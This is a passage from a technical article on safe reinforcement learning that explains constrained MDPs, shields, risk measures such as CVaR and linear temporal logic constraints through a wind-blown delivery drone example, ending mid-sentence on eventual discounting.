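# Safe reinforcement learning: cost functions, shields, runtime monitors and formal verification

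## What safe reinforcement learning tries to guarantee

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent takes an action, its environment changes, and it receives a number called the reward. Over many attempts, or episodes, it adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Researchers have used the method to play Go, control robots, run data-centre cooling and fine-tune language models. Safe reinforcement learning adds limits on what the agent may do while pursuing reward. For example, a robot arm must not strike a person, and an agent that chooses treatments must not exceed a maximum dose. Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee that the agent will respect such limits, because it has to try actions to find out what they do, and the highest-scoring behaviour it learns may still include harmful actions.

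*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, gives the example of a drone delivering a package in wind. The drone must reach a target cell on a grid where some cells contain buildings. Each cell has a wind direction, and there is a 5% chance that the wind pushes the drone that way. The drone receives a reward for reaching the target and a small penalty for every step, so short paths earn the most reward. The shortest path runs close to the buildings, where one gust can cause a crash.

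### Rewards, costs and limits

The standard mathematical description of such a problem is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, the probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$ of reaching state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, a reward $r(s,a)$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. For the drone, a state is the cell it occupies and an action is a move north, east, south or west. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the drone got there.

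A policy, written $\pi$, is the agent's rule for choosing actions: for each state it gives a probability to each available action. The return of an episode is the discounted sum of its rewards. Because both the wind and the policy may involve chance, the same policy produces different returns on different flights, and ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest average, the expected return:

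$$J_r(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

A constrained MDP (CMDP) adds a second number at each step, the cost $c(s,a)$, which records harm or risk and stays separate from the reward. It also adds a cost limit $d$, the largest amount of cost that the requirement permits. The problem becomes

$$\max_\pi\; J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma_c^t\, c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le d,$$

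where $\gamma_c$ is a discount factor for cost. Suppose the drone incurs a cost of 1 when it enters a building's cell, which ends the flight, and 0 at every other step. Without discounting, its expected total cost is then simply the probability of a crash, and $d = 0.03$ permits three crashes per hundred flights on average.

Eitan Altman worked out the theory of CMDPs in a 1999 book. Twenty years later, *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei) proposed constrained reinforcement learning as the standard formalism for safe exploration, and it has since become the most common one. The formulation assumes that some policy meets the limit, as *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025) states explicitly. If the wind is so strong that every route to the target breaks the limit, the problem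 has no solution, and the operator must either accept more risk or keep the drone on the ground.

### Why a penalty is not a limit

Subtracting points from the reward whenever something bad happens is simpler than setting a cost limit, and many designers start there, but it lets the drone trade safety for reward. Suppose a shortcut earns the drone 5 extra points and carries a 1% chance of a crash, for which the designer subtracts 100 points. The expected penalty is 0.01 × 100 = 1 point, so the shortcut still gains 4 points on average. A drone that has learned well will take it on every flight and crash about once in a hundred flights, because doing so maximizes the reward the designer specified.

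The designer can raise the penalty, and above 500 points the shortcut lowers the expected reward. But that threshold depends on the shortcut's 5-point gain and 1% risk, which the designer rarely knows beforehand. At the same risk, a shortcut that gains 10 points would need a penalty above 1,000.

Requirements that fall between "always" and "never" are even harder to express as a penalty. Suppose the operator accepts crashes on at most 0.5% of flights. The best policy within that limit takes the shortcut on a random half of the flights and gains 2.5 points on average. (In Altman's theory, the optimal policy of a CMDP may have to randomise.) If a penalty of $C$ points per crash replaces the limit, taking the shortcut on a fraction $p$ of flights yields $p \times (5 - 0.01C)$ extra points. This is linear in $p$, so the drone should always take the shortcut when $C$ is below 500 and never when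 it is above 500. At exactly 500 every value of $p$ scores the same, so no value of $C$ makes one half the single best fraction.

*Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) makes the same case for deep learning in general. It argues that a penalty coefficient sets the tradeoff between performance and harm but does not directly set the resulting level of harm. In one of its examples, at least half of a neural network's parameters had to be zero. Finding a coefficient that met this target without overshooting it took seven full training runs, whereas a constrained method can meet it in one. Coefficients also rarely transfer from one task to another. A limit is stated in the units of the harm itself, so people can check it and see when someone relaxes it, whereas lowering a coefficient can pass for routine tuning. The objection applies only to non-negotiable requirements. A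 penalty works well for a preference, such as an operator wanting the drone to save battery.

Very large penalties cause their own problems. Some methods penalise only the cost above the limit $d$, which puts the limit back into the formula. According to *CSPO* (2026), a smooth penalty of this kind generally matches the constrained problem exactly only as its coefficient goes to infinity, and large coefficients make training noisier and the resulting policy too cautious. In the extreme case, the agent stops acting altogether. *RLVP* (2026), which penalises each rule-breaking action of a phone agent, such as acting without proper authentication, calls this the inaction trap and gives four design rules for avoiding it.

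Penalties can give a robot an incentive to break a constraint. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) describes a training scheme in which breaking a constraint raises the probability that the episode terminates. As this probability rises, it scales down rewards and penalties by the same factor, including an unrelated penalty for using too much power. A robot that breaks the constraint therefore receives a smaller penalty for its power consumption, in addition to any gain from the violation itself. The paper's remedy was to rewrite every penalty as a non-negative reward for the desired behaviour.

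### Three places to act

The CMDP approach constrains the learning: the training algorithm seeks to maximize reward while keeping the estimated cost under the limit. This requires little knowledge of the environment. The agent needs a cost signal at each step, but nobody has to specify the transition probabilities, because the algorithm estimates average cost from experience. Unless that experience comes from a simulator or old records, it includes real violations.

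A shield is a separate component that sits between the agent and the environment and blocks unsafe actions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh et al., 2018) brought the idea to reinforcement learning. Its shield checks each action the agent chooses and corrects it only if it would break the specification. This requires a model of what each action can lead to, but the model can leave out anything that doesn't affect safety. A delivery drone's shield, for example, must represent buildings and wind but can ignore the temperature and the delivery address.

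Goodall, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Tutorial AAMAS 2026*, describe how a shield's guarantee depends on the quality of its model of the safety-relevant dynamics. If those dynamics are known exactly, a shield can rule out violations or quantify their probability. A deliberately pessimistic model supports a worst-case guarantee. If the model is learned from data, the guarantee holds only with high confidence, or only as far as calibration on past observations supports it.

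The remaining option is to leave training unchanged and check the trained agent. Giacobbe, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2021) wrote 42 safety properties for 31 Atari video games and found that the best available agents violated most of them. These agents scored very well, so good performance should not be taken as evidence of safety. The method required only the emulator, the program that runs the game. A mathematical proof about a policy also requires a description of the environment that is precise enough to reason about. One form of proof relies on a certificate, a function over states whose properties a computer can check piece by piece. Zikelic (2025) notes that the established methods for neural controllers with certificates consider deterministic systems, so they would not cover the drone's random gusts.

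These approaches work well together because each depends on different assumptions. A team might train the drone under a cost limit, fly it with a shield and still test the finished policy.

### Four questions for a safety claim

A claim that a drone is safe can be checked only if it specifies whether safety holds during training or only afterwards; whether it holds on average, with a stated probability, or always; over what length of time; and under which model of the environment.

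Whether safety holds during training matters most when the agent learns in the real world. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* announcement gives the example of a factory robot arm that flails at random early in training because it does not yet know what to do, and could hit someone nearby. In a simulator the flailing hurts nobody, but Ray and colleagues still expected training to move out of simulators because some things, such as how people interact with an AI system, are hard to simulate. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) separates existing algorithms that aim for safety only once learning has converged from those that try to guarantee it throughout. Its table lists no theoretical safety guarantee of either kind for constrained policy optimization, one of the best-known training algorithms. Offline learning avoids the danger during training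 because the agent learns from a fixed set of past data and never acts in the real environment, though the finished policy must still be safe when it is used there.

A limit on expected cost, as in the CMDP, constrains the average across episodes, not the cost of any single episode. For example, a drone's cost might be the number of restricted airspace cells it enters, with a limit of 1 per flight on average. A drone that enters one restricted cell on every flight meets this limit, and so does a drone that enters none on 99 flights and 100 on the next. An operator who wants to guard against the second case needs a stricter constraint, such as a limit on the probability that a flight enters more than a few restricted cells.

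Stricter safety requirements usually reduce reward, as the drone experiment illustrates. Its shields blocked any action after which the risk of a crash within 20 steps would exceed a threshold, even if the drone flew as safely as possible from then on. With thresholds of 3% and 5%, the drone still flew between the buildings, only slightly further from the walls than a drone with no shield. With a threshold of zero, it flew around the buildings and earned a lower final reward. The drones that were allowed some risk also learned faster than both the zero-threshold drone and the one with no shield.

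A probabilistic guarantee usually needs a horizon, like the 20 steps in that experiment, because risk accumulates over time. If a drone has a 0.1% chance of crashing at each step, independent of the others, its risk is about 2% over 20 steps and about 63% over 1,000 steps. Over an unlimited flight, a crash is certain. The horizon could be the length of the mission or the life of the battery.

Discounting keeps the sum finite even when it runs forever, but it works poorly for safety. Goodall and colleagues point out that a policy can lower its discounted cost by delaying violations. With a cost discount of 0.99 per step, a crash at step 400 counts as $0.99^{400}$, or about 0.018, so a drone that is certain to crash at that step would satisfy a cost limit of 0.03.

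All these numbers also depend on a model. The 5% chance of displacement is an assumption about the wind. If a planned route has one step at which a gust would cause a crash, the flight's risk under the model is 5%, but on a day when gusts are three times as frequent, the true risk is 15%. A designer can drop the probabilities and treat the wind as an opponent that may push the drone at any moment. The guarantee is then absolute, but only against the opponent in the model. If that opponent can push the drone one cell at a time, the guarantee does not cover a storm that pushes it two. A correct wind model also does not help if the drone's camera system misclassifies a glass façade as open sky. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* acknowledges that a shield offers no protection against a state that its model wrongly marks as harmless.

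### The order of work

The drone's engineers must first decide how to state the safety requirement as a constraint. Rules about order and timing ("after a low-battery warning, land before doing anything else") need a formal language that can express sequences. Sometimes nobody can write the cost function down, so the engineers must learn it from examples or from people's judgements. They can then train a policy under the constraint.

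Engineers then add safeguards around the policy. A shield suits a drone that moves from cell to cell. For a drone that sets its rotor thrust continuously, engineers use a safety filter, which changes each command only as much as safety requires. During flight, a runtime monitor reports whether the requirement is met, broken or still undecided. Engineers must also test the finished policy and, where the mathematics permits, formally verify it with a proof that covers every case in the model.

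If the company opens in a second city, it can keep the limit of three crashes per hundred flights, but the shield and any proof about the policy are based on the first city's buildings and winds.

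## Choosing a form for the safety constraint

Suppose a drone's operator wants it to stay out of restricted airspace. The engineers have to express that requirement as an inequality, and the survey by Wachi and colleagues lists seven common ways to do so. The choice matters because the same behaviour can satisfy one inequality and violate another.

The earlier example of two drones that both average one restricted cell per flight shows the difference. Suppose every flight lasts 100 steps, and each step in a restricted cell costs 1. Policy A spends one step in a restricted cell on every flight, and that step is equally likely to be any of the 100. Policy B stays out of restricted cells on 99 flights out of 100 and spends all of the remaining flight in them.

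| Quantity that a constraint can limit | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected total cost (here also the expected number of unsafe steps) | 1 | 1 |
| Expected cost at any given step | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Probability of at least one violation in a flight | 100% | 1% |
| Highest cost at a single step | 1 | 1 |
| Highest total cost of a flight | 1 | 100 |
| Mean total cost of the worst 5% of flights | 1 | 20 |

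An operator who wants few flights with any violation would choose B, and one who fears a very bad flight would choose A.

### Limits on an average

The usual CMDP constraint, $J_c(\pi)\le d$, limits the expected total cost. It is popular largely because it is easy to compute with. As Kushwaha and colleagues describe, expected reward and expected cost are both weighted sums of the discounted share of time that a policy spends taking each action in each state, so in a small, known environment a standard linear program finds the best policy within the limit.

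If the designer can list the unsafe states but cannot say how bad each one is, the cost can simply be 1 in an unsafe state and 0 elsewhere. The constraint then limits the expected number of unsafe steps:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{H}\gamma_c^t\,\mathbf{1}(s_t\in S_{\text{unsafe}})\Big]\le d,$$

where $H$ is the length of the episode. This treats a scraped wall and an injured bystander alike. A graded cost can separate them, but it also sets an exchange rate. If a scrape costs 1 and an injury costs 50, a limit on the average permits one injury in place of 50 scrapes. When no such exchange is acceptable, each level of severity needs its own cost and its own limit, which a CMDP allows.

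A limit can also apply to the expected cost at each step, $\mathbb{E}_\pi[c(s_t,a_t)]\le d_t$ for every $t$. Wachi and colleagues prove that a limit on expected total cost is a special case of this form, where $d_t$ is the expected amount of the total limit remaining at step $t$. That amount depends on the policy, so the designer cannot set it in advance. The constraint still averages over flights, so it cannot distinguish A from B.

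Averages can also hide harm within a single episode. If a drone may make up to 60 decibels of noise and the constraint adds up the differences from 60, a step at 40 cancels out a step at 80. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints* (2023) avoids this by counting only the excess over the threshold, $\max(c-\tau,0)$, so quiet steps can't offset loud ones.

### The probability of any violation

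A joint chance constraint limits the probability that an episode contains any violation at all:

$$\Pr_\pi\big[\,s_t\in S_{\text{unsafe}}\text{ for some }t\le H\,\big]\le\delta.$$

This often matches what people mean by an acceptable risk, but it is hard to optimize. The probability is not a sum of separate costs for each step, because an unsafe step adds nothing if the flight has already had one. Most methods therefore use an approximation. A common one replaces the probability with the expected number of unsafe steps, which is never smaller:

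$$\Pr_\pi[\text{any unsafe step}]\;\le\;\sum_{t}\Pr_\pi[s_t\in S_{\text{unsafe}}]\;=\;\mathbb{E}_\pi[\text{number of unsafe steps}].$$

A policy that keeps the expected number of unsafe steps below $\delta$ must also keep the probability of a violation below $\delta$. Wachi and colleagues call such a substitute a conservative approximation, because every policy it admits meets the original constraint, but it may also reject policies that do. Suppose a drone has a 1% chance of straying into danger and then stays there for 10 steps. Its expected number of unsafe steps is 0.01 × 10 = 0.1. An operator who accepts a 5% chance of a violation should accept this drone, but the substitute rejects it because 0.1 is above 0.05. For policy B, the expected number is 100 times the probability.

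The gap disappears if each episode can incur the cost only once, as with a crash that ends the flight. For violations that do not end the episode, the designer can add a marker to the state that records whether one has occurred, and assign a cost only to the first.

### What discounting hides

The substitution also requires $\gamma_c=1$. With discounting, the weighted count can fall below the true probability, as it did for the drone that was certain to crash at step 400, so the approximation is no longer conservative.

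Discounting can also hide prolonged harm. If an agent is unsafe at every step of the second half of a 1,000-step episode, the undiscounted cost is 500. With a discount factor of 0.99, the cost is about 0.65, less than that of one unsafe step at the start.

In practice, training and testing often measure cost differently. In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026), the algorithms learned to predict discounted future cost, with a factor of 0.99 in the paper's own method, while the tests added up undiscounted cost over as many as 1,000 steps. A stricter risk measure does not remove the problem. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) constrains the worst cases of the discounted total, so it also gives little weight to late harm.

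The simplest remedy is to leave the cost undiscounted if the task ends, but the undiscounted sum may be infinite if it doesn't. One alternative for tasks without an end is to limit the long-run average cost per step, though a single crash does not change that average.

### Limits that hold every time

Some limits leave no room for averaging. Kushwaha and colleagues give the examples of a motor's maximum torque, a drone's altitude corridor and the largest safe dose of a drug, where exceeding the limit once can do irreversible damage. The corresponding constraint is

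$$\Pr_\pi[c(s_t,a_t)\le d_t]=1\quad\text{for every }t.$$

The limit $d_t$ may be constant or change over time, as a speed limit does along a road. Such a constraint does not limit the total cost. If it allows a cost of 1 per step, policy B can stay in restricted airspace for the whole flight without violating it.

To restrict accumulation, the designer can require the total to stay within the limit almost surely, meaning with probability one:

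$$\Pr_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{H}\gamma_c^t\,c(s_t,a_t)\le d\Big]=1.$$

With $d=1$, policy A meets this constraint and policy B does not. Any policy that meets it also meets the same limit on expected total cost, since an average cannot exceed the largest value.

Wachi and colleagues show that, if costs are never negative, this limit on the total is equivalent to requiring that the cost at each step not exceed the remaining allowance. A drone that may enter three restricted cells per flight and has already entered two can enter only one more. The limit at each step therefore depends on how many restricted cells the drone has already entered, so a policy whose only input is the drone's current cell cannot follow it.

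Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, solve this by adding the remaining allowance to the state, a technique called state augmentation. The name comes from "safety augmented". The allowance $z$ starts at the limit and shrinks as cost accumulates:

$$z_0=d,\qquad z_{t+1}=\frac{z_t-c(s_t,a_t)}{\gamma_c}.$$

While $z_t$ is zero or more, the agent receives its ordinary reward. Once $z_t$ falls below zero, a fixed penalty replaces the reward at every step. The result is an unconstrained MDP, so any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can train on it. Because the policy can observe $z_t$, it can take risks early in a flight and become careful as the allowance runs out.

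If the penalty is infinite and some policy avoids it with certainty, the best policy in the new MDP is also the best policy that meets the limit almost surely. In practice the penalty must be finite, so in theory this match is only approximate, though it improves as the penalty grows. A larger penalty does not always improve training, however. On a double pendulum, raising the penalty from 0 to 100 reduced the number of test runs with unusually high cost, but penalties of 10,000 and 100,000 increased it, which Sootla and colleagues attribute to numerical problems.

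Discounting changes what an "almost surely" constraint guarantees. The update divides the unspent allowance by $\gamma_c$ at every step, so with a discount of 0.99 the unspent allowance grows by about 1% per step. A drone that starts with an allowance of 1 and spends nothing for 400 steps has an allowance of about 56. Sootla and colleagues set the discount to 1 in their experiments.

In those experiments, three standard algorithms were given the allowance and trained to swing up a pendulum without spending too long near a forbidden angle. Every test run stayed within the limit, while algorithms that constrained the average broke it in some runs. With five training runs and 100 test runs for each training run, zero violations are still compatible with a true violation rate of about 0.6%, so the result supports the method but doesn't show that the limit holds with probability one. On a harder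 navigation task, a few runs exceeded the limit even with the allowance.

The double pendulum is also an example of how a limit on the average can fail in a deterministic environment. Algorithms with such a limit learned to pursue the task from some starting positions and safety from others, which kept the average within the limit. The augmented policy had to respect the limit from every starting position.

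The operator can also change the limit after training, because it is just the starting value of $z$. Policies trained with random allowances between 5 and 100 met new limits within that range. However, the method does not prevent violations during training, and the paper does not cover cases with several constraints, each of which would add another variable to the state.

### The mean of the worst cases

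Conditional value at risk (CVaR) sits between an average and an absolute limit. For a total cost $C$ and a fraction $\alpha$, it is the mean of the worst fraction $\alpha$ of episodes:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(C)=\frac{1}{\alpha}\int_{1-\alpha}^{1}F_C^{-1}(u)\,du,$$

where $F_C^{-1}(u)$ is the cost at quantile $u$. (Some authors write 0.95 rather than 0.05 for the worst 5%.) In 100 typical flights of policy B, the worst five cost 100, 0, 0, 0 and 0, so the mean is 20. For policy A every flight costs 1, and so does the mean of the worst five. With $\alpha=1$, CVaR is the ordinary average. As $\alpha$ shrinks towards zero, it approaches the worst possible total.

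A related quantity, value at risk, is the smallest cost that no more than a fraction $\alpha$ of episodes exceed. At 5% it is 1 for policy A and 0 for policy B, because it does not depend on how far costs exceed it. Because CVaR is never smaller than value at risk, a limit $\text{CVaR}_\alpha(C)\le d$ guarantees that no more than a fraction $\alpha$ of episodes exceed $d$, and also restricts how far those episodes exceed it.

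Training algorithms often use an equivalent formula:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(C)=\min_{\nu}\Big\{\nu+\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(C-\nu,0)\big]\Big\}.$$

This replaces the tail with an ordinary expectation and one extra number, $\nu$, which the algorithm can adjust together with the policy. For policy B, the minimum is at $\nu=0$ and equals 1/0.05 = 20, as before.

The main difficulty is estimating the tail of the cost distribution. In 100 test flights of policy B, there is a 37% chance that the high-cost flight never occurs, in which case every estimate of the tail will be zero. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) found that CVaR estimates become unstable when the constraint permits very few violations. It instead uses Cantelli's inequality, which bounds the probability of a high cost using only the mean and variance.

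Other methods assume a shape for the cost distribution. According to *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026), one well-known algorithm assumes a bell curve, which can fail when rare costs are very large. For Policy B, a bell curve with the same mean and variance gives a mean of about 28 for the worst 1%, when the true value is 100. Neural networks that estimate many quantiles of the cost avoid this assumption.

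*Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2025) applies CVaR to the cost of individual steps, not to the total cost of an episode. If we ignore discounting, this choice makes policies A and B identical again. Each spends 1% of its steps in restricted cells, so the worst 5% of steps have a mean cost of 0.2 for both.

### Whole episodes or one step at a time

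CVaR over a whole episode is a static risk measure because it is evaluated once, from the start, on the total cost. Researchers disagree about whether static measures suit sequential decisions, because an assessment made at the start can reverse when new information arrives.

Suppose the wind is equally likely to be strong or weak, and the operator compares two plans by the mean cost of their worst half of outcomes. The shortcut has a cost of 10 or 0 with equal probability in strong wind, and 2 or 0 with equal probability in weak wind. The detour always has a cost of 9 in strong wind and 1 in weak wind. Before the wind is known, the shortcut looks safer, because its worst half has a mean of (10 + 2)/2 = 6 and the detour's has a mean of 9. Once the wind is known, the detour looks safer in either case, with 9 against 10 in strong wind and 1 against 2 in weak wind. *Tight Approximations of Dynamic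 Risk Measures* (2011) describes this kind of reversal, called time inconsistency, and notes that it prevents the use of dynamic programming, which solves a problem backwards one stage at a time.

The alternative is to apply the risk measure at every step, working back from the end:

$$\rho_t=\text{CVaR}_\alpha\big(c_t+\rho_{t+1}\big).$$

In the example, this gives 10 for the shortcut and 9 for the detour before take-off, so the detour is the safer plan both before and after the wind is known. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) adds that the best policy under such a measure needs only the current state, whereas the best policy under a static measure may depend on the past.

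Consistency makes the measure more pessimistic. The detour has a higher mean cost than the shortcut, 5 against 3, and is also worse over the worst half of all flights. The pessimism also compounds. If each of two legs independently has a 10% chance of costing 10, the worst 10% of whole flights have a mean cost of 11. The step-by-step measure gives 20 because it counts the bad outcome on both legs, which happens on only 1% of flights.

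Supporters of the two approaches want protection from different risks. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Iterated CVaR Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* (2025) favours the step-by-step measure for keeping an agent out of catastrophic states. *Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures* (2025) argues that static measures are easier to interpret because they limit the worst cases over an entire episode.

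The static measure is better for a requirement about whole flights, such as "the worst 5% of flights must average no more than five restricted cells", because the step-by-step number does not correspond to any fixed percentage of flights. The reversal also matters less if the operator judges the policy once, before take-off, and the drone then carries it out. The policy does need some memory. Sootla and colleagues cite earlier work proving that the best policy for minimising CVaR depends on the accumulated cost as well as the current state, so state augmentation helps here too.

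Another approach adds the risk level to the state instead of the accumulated cost, and is meant to produce policies for every risk level at once. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025) investigates why it has failed and recommends training a separate policy for each risk level.

### Does a stricter form produce safer behaviour?

Tetteh and Fleming tested policies from five standard CMDP algorithms on navigation tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a public benchmark in which simulated robots work around hazards. In the worst 10% of episodes, the average cost was 4.4 to 18.2 times the limit of 25 per episode. Most of these policies also had a mean cost above the limit, so an ordinary test of mean cost would have caught them. The exception was constrained policy optimization, which on the easiest task had a mean cost of 19, within the limit, but averaged 139 in its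 worst 10% of episodes.

The paper then tested four stricter kinds of constraint on the same type of task, including a remaining allowance, as in *Sauté RL*, and two methods that used CVaR. None brought the worst 10% within the limit. As the constraints tightened, the robots collected almost no reward, yet the tail cost on the easiest task stayed above about 130.

Results were much better for simulated walking and running robots with a speed limit. A method that penalised CVaR met the tail limit in every training run on three of four such tasks while still earning high reward. Penalising CVaR was not essential, because a variant that penalised the mean also succeeded on the two tasks where it was tested. So did ordinary algorithms with a lower limit on average cost, though the evidence for these algorithms comes from single training runs.

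Tetteh and Fleming suggest that the tail is controllable when a policy can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and rewarding. One running robot was safe in all of its test episodes, while a robot that had to press buttons among hazards was safe in only 7%. The explanation is plausible but unproven, because every success was on a locomotion task, every failure was on a navigation task, and most results rest on three training runs. A safe and useful policy could exist for the navigation tasks, but the failures show that an engineer who writes a CVaR limit into the problem must still measure the tail of the finished policy.

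### What speaks for each form

A limit on expected total cost suits harm that adds up over many episodes and that the operator can tolerate, such as wear on the rotors. More algorithms are available for it than for any other form. The simpler version, which counts unsafe steps, is useful when the designer can list the dangerous states but has no defensible way to rate their severity.

A joint chance constraint fits when any violation means failure and the size of the violation hardly matters, as with a crash on landing. A limit on the expected number of unsafe steps is a reasonable substitute if violations are brief or end the episode. If violations tend to last, this limit will rule out policies that the operator would have accepted.

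Limits at every step are right for physical thresholds such as torque. They also have an advantage during learning, because algorithms that guarantee safety throughout training typically use this form, according to Wachi and colleagues. An almost-sure limit on the total suits a fixed allowance, such as a patient's cumulative radiation dose. Both forms usually reduce reward, and randomness in the environment can make them impossible to meet. For example, if the wind can always push the drone into a restricted cell, no flight plan satisfies a limit of zero.

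CVaR is the natural choice when rare episodes could be far worse than the rest and some risk is unavoidable. It needs enough data to estimate the tail, so a limit on the worst 10% of episodes is much easier to check than one on the worst 0.1%.

An operator can also combine forms, for example by limiting thrust at each step, average noise and crash probability. Each form still requires a cost defined on the current state and action. A rule about order, such as landing after a low-battery warning, fits only if the state records that the warning has occurred.

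## Writing constraints about sequences of events

Suppose the operator adds a rule that the drone must land within 30 steps of loading a parcel. A cost function that depends only on the drone's position and action cannot express this rule, because it assigns the same cost to a drone hovering over a cell 5 steps after loading and to one hovering over the same cell 40 steps after loading. The state must therefore include some record of the past. Storing the whole flight would make almost every state unique, so the agent could rarely learn from earlier visits to the same state. If engineers write the rule in a formal language, they can mechanically derive a record that holds only what the rule requires.

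### Linear temporal logic

The usual choice is linear temporal logic (LTL), which computer scientists first used to verify software and hardware. An LTL formula describes a sequence of time steps. It starts from atomic propositions, which are facts that are true or false at each step, such as *load* (the drone has just attached a parcel) and *land* (it has just touched down). A labelling function $L(s)$ lists the propositions that are true in state $s$. Formulas combine propositions with "and", "or", "not" and "implies", and with four temporal operators:

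| Operator | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $X\varphi$ ("next") | $\varphi$ holds at the next step |
| $F\varphi$ ("eventually") | $\varphi$ holds now or at some later step |
| $G\varphi$ ("always") | $\varphi$ holds now and at every later step |
| $\varphi\,U\,\psi$ ("until") | $\psi$ holds at some point, and $\varphi$ holds at every step before it |

The order of operators changes a formula's meaning. $GF\,\textit{charging}$ means that the drone returns to its charger again and again, while $FG\,\textit{charging}$ means that from some point on it never leaves. A drone that alternates forever between the charger and the air satisfies only $GF\,\textit{charging}$.

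LTL has no operator for "within 30 steps", so the loading rule needs one term for each permitted step:

$$G\big(\textit{load}\to(X\,\textit{land}\,\vee\,XX\,\textit{land}\,\vee\dots\vee\,X^{30}\textit{land})\big).$$

This rule is a safety property, a requirement that something bad never happens. Formally, every sequence that violates a safety property has a bad prefix, a finite beginning that no continuation can repair. Here, a bad prefix is any flight in which 30 steps have passed since loading without a landing. Without the deadline, the rule would be $G(\textit{load}\to F\,\textit{land})$, which has no bad prefixes, because a drone that has flown for a million steps could still land on the next one. This version is a liveness property, a requirement that something good eventually happens. Adding the deadline turns it into a safety property, whose violations an observer can detect.

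According to the tutorial by Goodall and colleagues, a formula is a safety property if it uses only $G$, $X$, "and" and "or", with "not" applied only to single propositions. The loading rule meets this condition because "*load* implies *land*" means "not *load*, or *land*".

### From a rule to an automaton

Software can translate any LTL safety formula into a deterministic finite automaton that detects its bad prefixes. The automaton reads the labels at each step and moves to exactly one next state. With a deadline of one step, the loading rule is $G(\textit{load}\to X\,\textit{land})$, and its automaton needs three states. In $q_0$ the drone has no deadline, in $q_1$ it must land at the next step, and in $q_2$ it has broken the rule.

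| Current state | Labels at the new step | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| $q_0$ | no *load* | $q_0$ |
| $q_0$ | *load* | $q_1$ |
| $q_1$ | *land*, no *load* | $q_0$ |
| $q_1$ | *land* and *load* | $q_1$ |
| $q_1$ | no *land* | $q_2$ |
| $q_2$ | anything | $q_2$ |

The product MDP pairs each environment state $s$ with the automaton's state $q$. If $\delta$ stands for the transition table, the new probabilities are

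$$P^{\otimes}\big((s',q')\mid(s,q),a\big)=\begin{cases}P(s'\mid s,a)&\text{if }q'=\delta(q,L(s')),\\0&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The environment moves as before, and the automaton follows the labels of the state it reaches. Suppose the drone has just loaded, so the automaton is in $q_1$. Its descent succeeds with probability 0.7, and a gust keeps it in the air with probability 0.3. The product MDP then moves to (pad, $q_0$) with probability 0.7 and to (air, $q_2$) with probability 0.3. If the designer marks every pair that contains $q_2$ as unsafe, the probability of breaking the rule at this step is the probability of reaching a marked state, 0.3. This holds in general:

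$$\Pr_\pi[\text{the flight satisfies the rule}]=1-\Pr_\pi[\text{the product MDP reaches a marked state}].$$

In the product MDP, the rule about history becomes a rule about unsafe states, so engineers can enforce it with any constraint that works for unsafe states, such as a limit on a cost incurred only at the first violation. If the product MDP is finite, some policy that depends only on the current pair $(s,q)$ is at least as safe as every policy that uses the full history.

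An agent can learn in the product MDP without knowing the transition probabilities. After each step, a small program reads the new labels, updates the automaton's state and adds that state to the policy's input.

### The price of a deadline

A deadline of $k$ steps requires $k+2$ automaton states: one for when no deadline is active, $k$ that count down, and one for a violation. (One countdown is enough even if the drone loads again before landing, because a landing in time for the oldest parcel is also in time for the newer ones.) The 30-step rule therefore needs 32 states, and on a grid of 1,000 cells the product MDP has up to 32,000 states.

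Several independent deadlines require a much larger automaton, because it must track every combination. If two parcels have separate landing pads and each has a 30-step deadline, the automaton needs up to 31 × 31 + 1 = 962 states. With three parcels, it needs up to 29,792 states, which brings the product MDP to almost 30 million states.

The agent doesn't need proportionally more flights, however, because the designer knows the automaton completely. When the drone moves from one cell to another, the algorithm in *Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay* (Voloshin, Verma and Yue, 2023) can calculate what the automaton would have done from each of its states. A single real move supplies a training example for every stage of the countdown. The paper reports faster learning with this method in both discrete and continuous environments.

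### Charging late violations in full

Ordinary discounting still gives almost no weight to a violation at step 400 in the product MDP. It can also distort goals that have no end, such as returning to a charger forever. For these goals, the automaton must visit accepting states infinitely often, and a common approach gives the agent a reward of 1 for each visit.

Voloshin and colleagues show how this can fail. Suppose action A always leads to a loop that reaches the charger every second step. Action B has a 0.6 probability of leading to a loop that reaches it at every step; otherwise, the drone gets stuck. With a discount factor of 0.99, A has a value of $1/(1-0.99^2)\approx 50$ and B has a value of $0.6/(1-0.99)=60$. The agent chooses B and fails 40% of the time, although A always satisfies the requirement.

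Their remedy, eventual discounting, applies the discount only at visits to accepting states and ignores the time between them. The weight on step $i$ is

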